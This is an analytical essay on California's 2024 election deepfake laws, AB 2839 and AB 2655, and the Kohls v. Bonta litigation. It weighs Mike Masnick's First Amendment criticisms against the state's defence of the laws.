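# Mike Masnick on California's 2024 election deepfake laws and Kohls v. Bonta

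## The Harris video, the two laws and the lawsuits

Mike Masnick is the founder and editor of Techdirt, a news and opinion site about technology and technology law. He had been writing it for nearly three decades by 2024, he noted in *Why I'm Joining The Bluesky Board*. In September of that year, California passed two laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655, against deceptive, digitally altered election material. Masnick argues that both violate the First Amendment because they restrict far more political speech than the lies about when, where and how to vote that courts have let states punish. He holds this view even though he called the video that set off the dispute "very, very stupid" on Techdirt and often criticizes Elon Musk, who spread it.

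Musk owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. Bluesky, a competitor, announced on 6 August 2024 that Masnick had joined its board. Keys (2024) called Bluesky a "Twitter clone" in *Bluesky appoints Mike Masnick to board of directors*. So when Musk's company later sued California, Masnick was supporting a rival of Bluesky.

### From the video to the signing

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". He had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to Judge John Mendez's October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*. On 26 July 2024 Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. Over clips from her real campaign videos, an AI imitation of her voice says that she is running because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility" in a debate, and describes her as "the ultimate diversity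 hire". The video also uses a real clip of Harris talking about "significance" as part of the joke. Kohls labelled the video "parody", and it carried a notice that its sound or visuals had been significantly edited or digitally generated.

Musk reposted the Harris video. The law professor Eric Goldman counted more than 100 million views in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom replied on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

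AB 2839 dates from 15 February 2024, five months before the Harris video, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839* (2024). The plaintiffs later argued in their *Memorandum in support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the video was the catalyst for the bill, which can be only partly right. The April draft exempted satire and parody outright, but the bill's treatment of parody later changed. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Kohls's lawyers allege that legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace the exemption with a labelling rule.

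Newsom signed three bills on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024), they were meant to remove deceptive content from large platforms, increase accountability and better inform voters. AB 2839 targeted people who distribute such content and took effect immediately. AB 2655 targeted the platforms that carry it, starting 1 January 2025. The third, AB 2355, requires political advertisements to disclose their use of AI, and Kohls did not challenge it. That night Musk shared the Harris video again, writing that the governor "just made this parody video illegal", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center.

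### The lawsuits

Kohls sued within the hour, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit filed against new state laws restricting parody, AI deepfakes* (2024). He challenged both laws in the federal court for the Eastern District of California, naming Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber as defendants. The first exhibit to his complaint was a post by Newsom. The next day Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case continues. Mendez granted one against most of AB 2839 on 2 October.

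Kohls's case relies on two ideas from First Amendment law. The first is strict scrutiny, the test that a law restricting speech because of its content must usually pass. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and does so by the least restrictive means. The second is compelled speech, a legal duty to say something one would not otherwise say, such as a duty to put a disclaimer on a joke.

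More plaintiffs followed. The docket in Pollard (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, gives the order:

- On 30 September 2024 The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued together with Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney who posts memes and political commentary. They filed in the Central District, but the case came to Mendez, who joined it to Kohls's on 24 October.
- On 14 November X Corp., Musk's company, brought a separate suit against AB 2655 alone.
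- On 27 November the video platform Rumble sued as well. Mendez added the Rumble and X Corp. cases to the same file in late December.

X Corp. added the argument that AB 2655 is preempted by Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that bars treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. A state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law, so a court could set AB 2655 aside on that ground without deciding whether the First Amendment protects deepfakes. In Techdirt's *ExTwitter's New Lawsuit Accurately Argues California Deepfake Law Violates First Amendment*, Masnick praised the complaint but noted that Musk was acting "for purely selfish reasons".

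The state agreed to hold off enforcing AB 2655 while the case went on. In March 2025 both sides asked for summary judgment, a final ruling that a judge may give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Mendez ruled against the state on both laws that August, and the state appealed.

### AB 2839: the people who share

News reports often conflate the two laws, so it is better to work from the statutes. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), AB 2839 applies to any "person, committee, or other entity". It covers paid advertisements and any other "election communication", which can include an unpaid post about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the vote count.

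The communication must contain materially deceptive content. That means audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or altered by digital means, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. Small edits, such as a change of brightness or the removal of background noise, do not count. The law then picks out false depictions of four subjects:

- a candidate, if the content is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
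- an elections official, if it is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome of an election;
- an elected official, if either of those harms is reasonably likely;
- a voting machine, ballot, polling place or other election equipment, if the content is likely to undermine confidence in the outcome.

A distributor is liable only for acting knowingly and "with malice". Malice here requires no ill will, only knowledge that the content is false or reckless disregard for the truth. Practically every parodist meets this standard, as a forger does, because anyone who invents a speech for a politician knows it is not real.

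The prohibition applies for the 120 days before any election in California. It continues until 60 days after the vote for material about elections officials or voting equipment. Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and any "recipient", which includes anyone who has seen or heard the material, may sue. They can seek an order to stop the distribution, damages, or both, and a plaintiff who wins also recovers attorney's fees. The plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases.

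The law exempts parody only if it carries a label reading "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" (with "image" or "audio" replacing "video" where needed). The label must be easy to read and no smaller than any other text in the picture, and in a video it must stay on screen throughout. For audio alone, a voice must read the label aloud at the start and end, and at least every two minutes in a longer recording. Anyone who knowingly reposts a parody without the required label also breaks the law.

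News organisations may show deceptive material if they make clear that it is not genuine, and broadcasters have some further protection for paid advertisements. Online services such as X are exempt from liability altogether under this law, but the companion law applied to them.

### AB 2655: the platforms that carry

AB 2655, formally the *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, applies to social networks, video-sharing sites, search engines and similar services with at least one million California users in the preceding twelve months. Bluesky had more than 6 million users in total in August 2024, so it might have had to comply as it grew.

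When a California resident reports content, the platform has 36 hours to respond and describe what it has or hasn't done. If the content meets the statute's conditions, the platform must remove it within 72 hours of the report, then find and remove identical or substantially similar copies. The conditions resemble those of AB 2839. The content must show a candidate, elections official or elected official appearing to do or say something they did not, and it must be likely to affect reputations, electoral prospects or confidence in the result. The platform itself must also know that the content meets these conditions or recklessly disregard that fact.

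The removal rule applies in the 120 days before an election, and until 60 days after it for content about elections officials. A milder duty to label the content as manipulated starts six months before the election and also covers some advertisements and election communications that the removal rule does not.

Ordinary viewers can report content under AB 2655 but cannot sue. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials can sue if they have reported something and are dissatisfied with the response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can also sue. All of these parties can obtain a court order against the platform but not damages.

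The two laws treat parody differently. AB 2655 does not apply to "satire or parody", labelled or not, while AB 2839 exempts parody only if it is labelled. The Associated Press report mentioned above described a law that let courts stop the distribution of deepfakes and impose civil penalties, and said that it "exempts parody and satire". That is true of AB 2655 but misleading about AB 2839, because it omits the label requirement. Masnick missed the same distinction in September 2024, when he wrote that Bonta could have had Kohls's suit dismissed because "the law exempts parody videos", if Newsom had kept quiet. That defence would have been much weaker against the challenge to AB 2839.

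### The Harris video under AB 2839

The election was on 5 November 2024, so the 120-day window opened on 8 July, and the video of 26 July fell inside it. But the law took effect only on 17 September, so Kohls's original upload did not break it. The open question was whether he could keep distributing the video or post another like it. Musk reposted the video on the night of the signing, after the law took effect.

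Several other elements are easy to meet. Kohls is a "person", and his video is a public communication on the internet about a candidate. The statute expressly includes presidential candidates who will appear on a California ballot. The video has Harris saying things she never said, and Kohls knew the voice was false because he had made it, which satisfies the malice element. To prove harm, a plaintiff would need to show only that damage to Harris's reputation or prospects was reasonably likely. A video with 100 million views that mocks her as unqualified could plausibly meet that test.

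The difficult element is deception, which depends on whether a reasonable person would take the video for an authentic record. The voice is close to Harris's and the pictures are real, so someone who saw ten seconds of it while scrolling might be fooled. Someone who heard the candidate call herself a diversity hire probably would not be. If no reasonable viewer would be fooled, the video is not materially deceptive content and needs no label. But the statute has a special rule for materially deceptive parody, so a video can be a parody and still meet the definition. A cautious creator would have to assume that this one does. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state could not say in court whether the video broke the law.

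If the video met the definition, Kohls's "parody" label would not have protected him, because it lacked the required wording, size and duration. The required label would have covered the whole frame, as Mendez noted, citing the complaint, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. Without that label, Harris or anyone else who had watched the video could have sued Kohls. They could also have sued Musk if he knowingly reposted it, but not X, because it is an online service. Even after AB 2655 took effect, X would not have had to remove the video if it counted as parody.

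California has since rewritten AB 2839's rules. Newsom signed the new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The window before an election is now 30 days, mere viewers can no longer sue, and parody needs no label if a reasonable person would recognise it as such. When a video needs a label, the label's type must be at least 4 percent of the display's height or width, whichever is less, regardless of the size of other text. Had those rules applied in 2024, the window would have opened on 6 October, and even after that date Kohls could have argued that the joke was obvious enough to need no label.

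## Masnick's argument against the laws

Masnick made his case in three Techdirt posts in 2024. He wrote the first in September, just after Newsom signed the bills, the second in October, when Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, and the third in November, when X Corp. sued over AB 2655. All three discuss the laws as California passed them, before the 2025 rulings and the 2026 rewrite. The posts are quick and contain a good deal of mockery, and Masnick often states a conclusion without the reasoning a lawyer would give. That reasoning is usually easy to supply, though some of it holds up much better than the rest.

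### Political speech and lies about voting

Masnick's main argument, in his September post on Techdirt, is that the First Amendment protects speech about elections more strongly than almost anything else, because the founders wanted open and sometimes bitter debate about the country's leaders. Courts have given states more room in one area, lies about when, where and how to vote. Both California laws also covered fakes that might damage a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, so Masnick expected courts to throw the laws out.

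On this view, a state may be able to punish someone who fakes a county clerk's voice to announce that voting has moved to Wednesday, but it cannot punish someone merely for faking a candidate's voice to make the candidate look foolish.

False speech falls outside the First Amendment in more than the "one area" Masnick had named. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, but it left room to punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation do. The state relied on that exception in the California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which defends AB 2839 as a ban on "knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm". By October Masnick had adjusted his wording, writing on Techdirt that "a very narrow set of false speech" lies outside the First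 Amendment and that California had gone beyond that set.

The disagreement is about which harms count. AB 2839 required only that harm to a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects" be reasonably likely. Nearly all political criticism aims to harm someone's electoral prospects, so a state can't treat lost votes as an injury in themselves. It has to show that forgery makes them one. That is the best reply to Masnick, and he never discusses it at length.

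The state's leading example supports Masnick's argument more than the state's. The California Attorney General begins with a call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A law confined to deception about voting could probably cover that call. AB 2839 was rather poorly suited to such deception. If someone faked an elections official giving the wrong polling date, the provision on elections officials applied only if the fake was likely to undermine confidence in the outcome. A false date could cause people to miss the vote without affecting their confidence in the outcome.

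### The exemptions for the press

Masnick also objected in September on Techdirt that AB 2655 exempted broadcasters, newspapers and magazines. A fake clip dangerous enough to justify removing it from X should be just as dangerous on television. If the state tolerates the clip there, it can hardly call removing it from X necessary, as strict scrutiny requires. Lawyers call a law with such gaps "underinclusive".

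The exemptions were narrower than he made them sound. X Corp.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) sets out their conditions. An online newspaper or magazine that published deceptive material was exempt only if it clearly disclosed that the material did not show a real event. A broadcaster that used a fake clip in a news programme had to tell the audience it was fake. The law was looser about paid advertisements on broadcast stations, but one of its exceptions was for advertisements that federal law requires a station to carry or forbids it to alter.

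Gaps in a law do not automatically invalidate it. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), one of the cases California cited, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, even though the ban allowed other kinds of fundraising. The Court held that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. Gaps can still suggest that a state is pursuing something other than its stated aim, or that it could achieve that aim with fewer restrictions.

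Masnick could have used the press exemptions to argue that the legislature had a milder remedy available. A newspaper could keep a clip on its website with a disclosure, but X had to take the same clip down. AB 2655 had a safe harbour for labelled fakes, but during the removal period it covered only candidates who posted fakes of themselves. As X Corp. noted, a caption gave no such protection to anyone else's post. A prominent enough caption might still stop a reasonable viewer from being fooled, which would take the clip outside the law's definition. Under strict scrutiny, the availability of a milder remedy is more damaging to the law than Masnick's complaint that newspapers were treated leniently.

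### Who decides what is parody

AB 2655 also exempted "satire or parody", but Masnick thought this would not save the law. He argued in the same post that everyone who shares a deepfake will claim to be joking, so every lawsuit will become an argument about whether it was really a joke. He thinks that is "something judges shouldn't be deciding".

He also listed the parody exemption among the law's gaps, along with the exemptions for newspapers and television. He therefore faults it both for letting too much through and for putting real parody at risk. Both complaints can be true, since they concern different videos. Because its boundary is unclear, the exemption may protect a forger who writes "parody" under a convincing fake and fail to protect a satirist whose joke is subtle.

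But the objection that the law covers too little is weak here. A fake that fools people does the same damage whether or not its maker was joking, so the satire exemption does leave a gap. Without the exemption, though, the law would restrict more protected speech and be easier to strike down. If a law can be struck down either for covering satire or for exempting it, no legislature can write a valid law on the subject. Some opponents of these laws might be happy with that result, but they should argue for it directly. The press exemptions are a fairer target because they depend on who is publishing.

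Masnick's point about judges is also too broad as he states it. Courts decide what counts as parody in copyright cases, where it can determine whether a use is fair. The Supreme Court did so for a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). However, those cases take years and don't affect how people vote. A dispute over a campaign video matters for a few weeks, and if a satirist wins after election day, the ruling comes too late for the video to serve most of its purpose.

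More seriously, a judge would often never see the video under AB 2655, because the platform decides first, within 72 hours of a report. X Corp. pointed out that the law did not define "satire or parody", and that it let candidates and officials sue a platform for leaving a post up but let nobody sue it for taking one down. A cautious company would therefore remove anything doubtful. That undercuts Masnick's prediction that everyone could avoid the law by claiming parody, since the platform decides whether to accept the claim. It also gives him a better argument, because the exemption would not protect satirists when they needed it.

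Masnick's discussion of parody in September is accurate only for AB 2655. Goldman described AB 2839 more accurately, as sparing "some labeled parodies and satire". By October Masnick was quoting Mendez's criticism of the label at length on Techdirt and agreeing that it was compelled speech. But he didn't mention that the judge's order, according to the docket in *Kohls v. Bonta*, did not block the part of AB 2839 on audio-only recordings. His readers would have thought that every labelling requirement had been blocked.

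### What Newsom's post gave away

The part of the affair Masnick enjoyed most was Newsom's post about the Harris video, in which the governor wrote that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal". X Corp. later quoted the line in its complaint. Masnick compared the post to "waving a giant red flag" to announce a First Amendment violation. He argued that by naming a piece of political mockery as his target, Newsom had shown that the law aims at mockery and not just at fraud. He also thought that without the post, Bonta could have replied that Kohls lacked standing, because people may sue in federal court only if they face a real injury or a credible threat of one.

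The post proves less about the bill's purpose than Masnick wanted. The bill predated the video, so the video can at most help explain the late change to the parody rule. Courts are also reluctant to judge statutes by what politicians say about them. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court declined to strike down an otherwise valid law because of its sponsors' alleged motives.

Masnick also read more into the post than its words support. In October he wrote that Newsom had directly stated he was signing the law to force Musk and X to remove the video. The sentence above is about making the video illegal, which fits AB 2839, the law covering people who share such material. AB 2655, which was not yet in force, covered removal by platforms.

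Masnick's point about standing is more useful, because a person who challenges a law before it is enforced needs evidence of a threat, and a statement from the governor who signed the law is good evidence. But the state had little chance of winning the quick dismissal he imagined in the challenge to AB 2839, because the law's label rule gave Kohls reason to worry whatever Newsom posted. The state's lawyers seem to have agreed, since none of the argument headings in the California Attorney General's brief is about standing. In one heading, they defend the label as a "safe harbor for parody or satire that is materially deceptive content", which concedes that parody can be materially deceptive content.

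Newsom's post may have hurt the case for the laws most by serving as an example. He had singled out a fairly obvious joke as the thing he wanted to make illegal, which made it harder for supporters to say that nobody would use the laws against one.

### The three grounds in X Corp.'s complaint

Masnick thought Kohls's complaint was "a bit sloppy". He was much more impressed by X Corp.'s, whose lawyers included Floyd Abrams, a veteran of First Amendment cases. In a November Techdirt post, he called it "a strong complaint" and quoted long stretches with approval. He singled out its arguments about prior restraint, the platform's own editorial rights, and Section 230.

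A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before a court has finally decided whether the law protects it. Courts treat it as worse than a penalty imposed afterwards because the public never hears the speech. X Corp. argued that AB 2655 created a system of such restraints. Officials and candidates could file fast-track suits seeking orders to remove posts. They had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a post met the statute's definition, but a post can meet that definition and still be protected speech. The 72-hour deadline also pushed platforms to remove material before any judge had reviewed it.

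One objection to calling AB 2655 a prior restraint is that it dealt with posts that were already online. X Corp. had an answer in *Garcia v. Google* (2015), where the federal appeals court that covers California called an order to take a film off YouTube a "classic prior restraint". The duty to find and remove substantially similar copies fits the label more easily, because it also applied to posts that users had yet to make. The deadline fits it less well, because a platform that removes a post out of caution is acting without a court order, even though the law encouraged that caution.

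One of X Corp.'s examples shows how far the law might reach. In August 2024 a Harris campaign account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, saying "sometimes the shoe fits" about the charge that Republicans are anti-union. The clip stopped just before he added "but not me, and not Donald Trump". It's hard to say whether this is a digitally modified video that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. A platform with three days to decide would be tempted to delete it, and the law would then have worked against the Democratic side.

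The editorial-rights argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate their users' posts. According to X Corp., *Moody* established that a platform is speaking when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper is when it chooses what to print, and that a state may not override those choices to get a mix of speech it prefers. X already had rules against misleading synthetic media, which allowed satire that did not cause significant confusion, and its Community Notes let users attach corrections. X Corp. argued that AB 2655 replaced these rules with California's judgment and so violated the company's rights as well as its users'.

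This appealed to Masnick because it let him apply one principle to both parties. In September he had called the California laws "equally as bad" as those from Texas, Florida and, to some extent, New York, and had compared Newsom with the Republican governors Greg Abbott and Ron DeSantis. Texas wanted to make platforms keep posts up, while California wanted to make them take posts down, and both states are wrong if the choice belongs to the platform. This consistency is a strength of his position that people who support only one of these states can't claim.

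Masnick overstated the precedent when he described *Moody* as "shooting down" the Republican-backed laws, because the Court struck down neither. It sent both cases back for more analysis, and according to Goldman (2024), in *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, a final answer was probably years away. The justices agreed that NetChoice, the trade association behind the challenge, had not shown the laws to be invalid on their face, meaning across their full range of uses. EPIC, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, interprets the decision as a call to settle such questions case by case. X Corp. guarded against the risk that a facial challenge would fail by also challenging AB 2655 as it applied to X.

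The majority said much in the platforms' favour but attached conditions. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Facebook's and YouTube's choices about their main feeds were protected "at least on the current record", and that Texas could not interfere "simply because it would prefer a mix of messages", as quoted by Koprowski in *U.S. Supreme Court Suspicious of State Social Media Regulation*. California could answer that it had no preferred mix and only wanted to keep forgeries away from voters. X Corp. argued that the law did prefer a viewpoint, because it targeted unflattering fakes and left flattering ones alone. That is mostly right, although the statute referred to harm to "a candidate", and a flattering fake of one candidate might harm a rival.

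Section 230 provides the most direct argument against AB 2655. Courts have held that it protects platforms from liability for publishing decisions, including whether to remove a user's post. AB 2655 let officials and candidates sue platforms over that decision, and X Corp. argued that Section 230 barred those suits. It cited *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), in which the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from an order to delete defamatory reviews. That ruling would counter a possible defense that AB 2655 was permissible because it allowed only court orders and not damages.

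X Corp. also made a claim under a part of Section 230 that protects companies for giving people tools to restrict objectionable material, treating the reporting form that AB 2655 required as such a tool. This looks strained, since the state would be penalising a company for an inadequate form, not for offering one. Masnick did not quote this claim. He was pleased that Musk's company was relying on Section 230 at all, given that Donald Trump, Musk's ally, had talked of taking its protections away from websites.

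None of the three grounds gives much support to Kohls's challenge to AB 2839, because that law did not apply to platforms and Section 230 does not shield people from liability for videos they make themselves. Against AB 2839, Masnick had to argue that political speech is protected, that the law's exceptions were narrow and that its label was a burden.

### Bad speakers, good lawsuits

Masnick supported the suits but had little good to say about the people behind them. He thought the Harris video was stupid and Musk's decision to share it "pathetic". In November he put his praise for X Corp. under the heading "broken-clocks" and hoped that Musk's lawyers would explain to him how the First Amendment works. He had also backed Musk, with similar reservations, against an earlier California law on social media transparency, which a federal appeals court found to violate the First Amendment.

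Separating the speech from the speaker is part of Masnick's argument. If protection depended on whether a joke was funny or its author admirable, someone in government would have to judge that, and the Harris video would probably fail. His dislike of the video also makes him more credible than its fans. His support for a competitor is slightly less selfless than it looks, because AB 2655 might eventually have applied to Bluesky too. But his reasoning doesn't depend on who owns the platform, and civil-liberties groups with no platform to protect made similar objections. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, complained that AB 2655 "forces large online platforms to censor on behalf of the state", even when the content is not defamatory (Terr, *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*).

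He spent less time on AB 2355, the law that makes political advertisers disclose their use of AI. In September he conceded that it "might be slightly more defensible, but not much", and called the requirement "kinda meaningless". He reasoned that campaigns will soon use AI for routine jobs such as fixing the lighting or adjusting the clouds, so viewers will learn very little from a notice that an advertisement used AI. This is an objection to the law's usefulness, and Masnick did not try to show that the law is unconstitutional.

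In September, Masnick predicted on Techdirt that courts would "pretty clearly toss out" AB 2839 and AB 2655, and wrote that the laws were so plainly unconstitutional that "even a poorly argued case should be able to win". In October, after the first injunction, he wrote there that he imagined Bonta would appeal, as the attorney general had in several other First Amendment cases, and suggested that Bonta instead spend the money on teaching Newsom and the legislature about the First Amendment. Bonta did not appeal that injunction, according to Kohls's lawyers in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the state waited to appeal until it had lost on both laws in 2025.

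## The case for the laws

California gave its fullest defence of AB 2839 in March 2025, when both sides were asking Mendez for summary judgment. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) accepted that the law restricts speech by its content and must pass strict scrutiny, but called it "one of the rare statutes that meets that standard".

Gail Pellerin, the assemblymember who wrote AB 2839, had run elections in Santa Cruz County before she joined the legislature. Her bill opens with findings that someone could now fake footage of an elections official admitting that voting machines are insecure, or a call from the governor telling millions of Californians that their polling place has moved. In the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, Berman,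 who wrote AB 2655, gave the example of a realistic video of a candidate taking a bribe. His office added that many platforms were cutting back the teams that deal with such material as the problem was getting worse. The state complained that the argument in court had so far been mostly about jokes, and none of these examples is a joke.

### Lies that cause concrete harm

The state argued, and Masnick accepts, that the First Amendment does not protect every lie. It then relied on *Moody*, under which Kohls and The Babylon Bee had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, because they wanted the judge to strike down the whole law. The California Attorney General listed uses of the law that looked constitutional. Some fake videos of candidates are defamatory. A fake call telling people not to vote defrauds them. Someone who fakes an opponent's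 words to win an election is lying for gain. The state compared this last case to *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), in which a federal appeals court upheld Idaho's bans on lying to obtain a farm's records and on lying to get a job there with intent to harm it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties research group in Washington, backed the state in April 2025. Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* compares AB 2839 to laws against impersonating government officers. Courts uphold those laws because the lie damages the work of government, and EPIC thinks a fake video of an elections official does the same. The brief also compares AB 2839 to the right to sue someone who exploits your name or likeness. In 1941 an Oregon court applied that right against a business that had signed a man's name to a letter urging the veto of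 a bill.

These comparisons fit only some of what AB 2839 covered. In the Idaho case, the court also struck down a ban on lying to get onto a farm, because such a lie may harm nobody. Votes are also not much like a farm's records. If winning votes counts as material gain, a state could punish any knowing lie in a campaign speech, even if nobody had altered a video, which goes far beyond what Masnick thinks a state may punish. The Oregon case would help a politician whose voice someone had cloned to endorse a rival, but Kohls was not faking an endorsement.

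EPIC took no position on whether AB 2839 could apply to Kohls, and it asked the judge to strike any invalid parts of the law and keep the rest, so one could accept its whole argument and still think that Kohls should win.

The state's lawyers also argued that existing law leaves a gap, because defamation suits protect reputations but not confidence in elections. Critics can point out that the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire $6 million without needing a law on election deepfakes. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025, so the older laws did not work perfectly.

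### Knowledge, malice and the calendar

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the elections and government campaign group California Common Cause, sponsored AB 2655. In its *First Amendment Notes*, CITED assured readers that "only bad actors have anything to worry about" from AB 2839, because it prohibited only deepfakes intended to deceive. The California Attorney General said the law required knowledge and malice, as defamation law does when the victim is a public figure, so it did not apply to anyone who shared a fake by accident or out of carelessness.

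CITED misdescribed AB 2839, which did not require intent to deceive, so satirists met its malice requirement as easily as forgers did. That matters less in a defamation suit, where the plaintiff must also show a damaging statement of fact. The comparable safeguard in AB 2839 was a test of whether a reasonable person would take the video for real, and the law relied almost entirely on that test to separate satire from fraud.

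The state defended the time limits by arguing that the risk of misleading voters is highest around an election, when they may have no chance to learn the truth before they vote. This is a good reason for a short window, but the original ban applied for 120 days before every election, which is long. California held statewide elections on 2 June and 3 November 2026. The original ban would have covered fakes of candidates for all but about a month between early February and the November vote if it had been in force. Those are also the months when people most want to mock candidates. The 30 days the legislature later chose fits the state's reasoning much better.

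### The label on parody

The California Attorney General argued that most parody needed no label because no reasonable person would believe, for example, that Donald Trump is Superman or that Gavin Newsom took the first step on the moon. In doubtful cases, the state argued, creators could add the label to be safe. It also argued that courts should judge the labeling rule by "exacting scrutiny", a test for disclosure rules that is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. Under this test, the rule must be proportionate to the state's interest but need not be the least restrictive means of serving that interest.

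The state's best evidence for requiring a label was how Musk shared Kohls's video. Kohls had called it a parody in its title, but Musk's post did not mention parody or digital alteration. A label inside the picture would have stayed on the video when it was shared, so people who saw it through Musk's post would have seen the warning.

The Superman and moon examples are easy, but the Harris video has a realistic voice saying absurd things. The state was in an awkward position because it used the video to show why voters need labels, which implies that the video might fool them, while insisting that the law generally left parody alone. Kohls's side replied that the required label would have filled the screen. Musk's repost is a reason to put some label in the video itself, but a small caption would have stayed with the video just as well as one in type as large as any other text. The state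 also thought a label would rarely spoil a parody, since the audience has to get the joke anyway. But a label can spoil deadpan humour, where part of the fun is working out that it is a joke.

### Whether corrections can keep up

The speed at which deepfakes spread is the hardest point for Masnick to answer. Courts usually prefer counterspeech to a ban, so a state that wants a ban must explain why answering the lie would not be enough. The California Attorney General argued that fakes can spread faster than corrections, partly because people share them in private groups and encrypted messages that officials can't see. The state's lawyers also called deepfakes "sticky", and their expert witness said that deepfakes keep influencing people who know they are fake.

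EPIC contrasted election deepfakes with the lies about military medals in an earlier Supreme Court case. The government can publish a list of medal winners that anyone can check, but no list exists of everything a candidate has ever said. EPIC also quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1927 recommended more speech as the remedy for falsehood only "if there be time". It argued that recommendation algorithms often keep corrections from reaching the people who saw the lie. It cited Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues' *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), which found that false stories were 70 percent more likely than true ones to be retweeted. The study's data ended in 2017, before political deepfakes were common, and it compared true stories with false ones rather than measuring how long a correction takes to reach people who saw a particular lie.

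Both laws were also slow. AB 2655 gave a platform up to 72 hours to act on a report, so a fake reported on the Sunday before a Tuesday election could lawfully stay up until the polls closed. Under AB 2839, somebody had to find the distributor, sue and persuade a judge. The threat of damages might deter a campaign consultant, but would do little to deter someone posting anonymously from abroad.

The "stickiness" argument also conflicts with the state's own law, AB 2839, which treated a label on a parody as sufficient. If fakes influence even people who know they are fake, a label will not protect those people.

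The argument about speed is most convincing for small races. CITED gave the example of a deepfake, posted right before election day, that shows a local mayor taking a bribe. A presidential candidate can get a denial onto the news within an hour, but a mayor in a town with no newspaper may have no good way to respond.

In practice, California officials have relied heavily on correction. When Trump alleged fraud in the June 2026 primary, Bonta said that calling out misinformation was the best way to counter it, according to NPR's *California's attorney general refutes Trump's baseless claim of election fraud* (2026). *How LA County registrar's office fights election misinformation* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the registrar answered false claims about the primary as they spread, including one that the late basketball player Kobe Bryant had voted. Bonta's remark fits poorly with his office's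 argument that only a ban would work, although he was not talking about deepfakes and a prompt answer does not always persuade people.

### How much harm the fakes have done

Masnick thinks the danger from deepfakes has mostly failed to appear. In August 2026, he argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that the fear of deepfakes "has been largely overhyped" and that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content. He allowed that deepfakes could still become a problem. The article was about European rules that make AI companies mark their systems' output. It discussed deepfakes in general, not only in elections, and gave no figures.

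Plenty of evidence shows that people make political deepfakes. The California Attorney General cited a database that had begun collecting them in 2023 and held close to 1,000 entries by March 2025. That count doesn't measure how many people believed them. The state's examples include a fake video of Trump kissing Musk's feet, surely a joke, which someone played on cafeteria screens at a federal department after the election. Another is a 2023 video in which a fake Biden announces a world war and a return of the draft. The state's evidence that this video misled people was that at least one viewer had asked whether it was real.

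The New Hampshire call is a better example, because its maker plainly meant to keep people from voting. Biden still won that primary easily as a write-in candidate, but the result doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of the call. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman said that deepfakes had destabilised elections in Argentina, Slovakia, Taiwan and Bangladesh, but offered no evidence. Slovakia comes closest to what the state feared. Two days before the 2023 election there, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing vote-rigging began to circulate, and his party lost, though it may have lost for other reasons.

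EPIC relied on a Russian-made video from October 2024 that appeared to show someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots. A single post of it drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours. But EPIC took that number from an NBC News story whose headline called the video fake, so the correction was quick too. The makers also seem to have staged the scene with fake ballots in front of an ordinary camera. If so, AB 2839 would not have applied, since it covered only digitally created or altered media.

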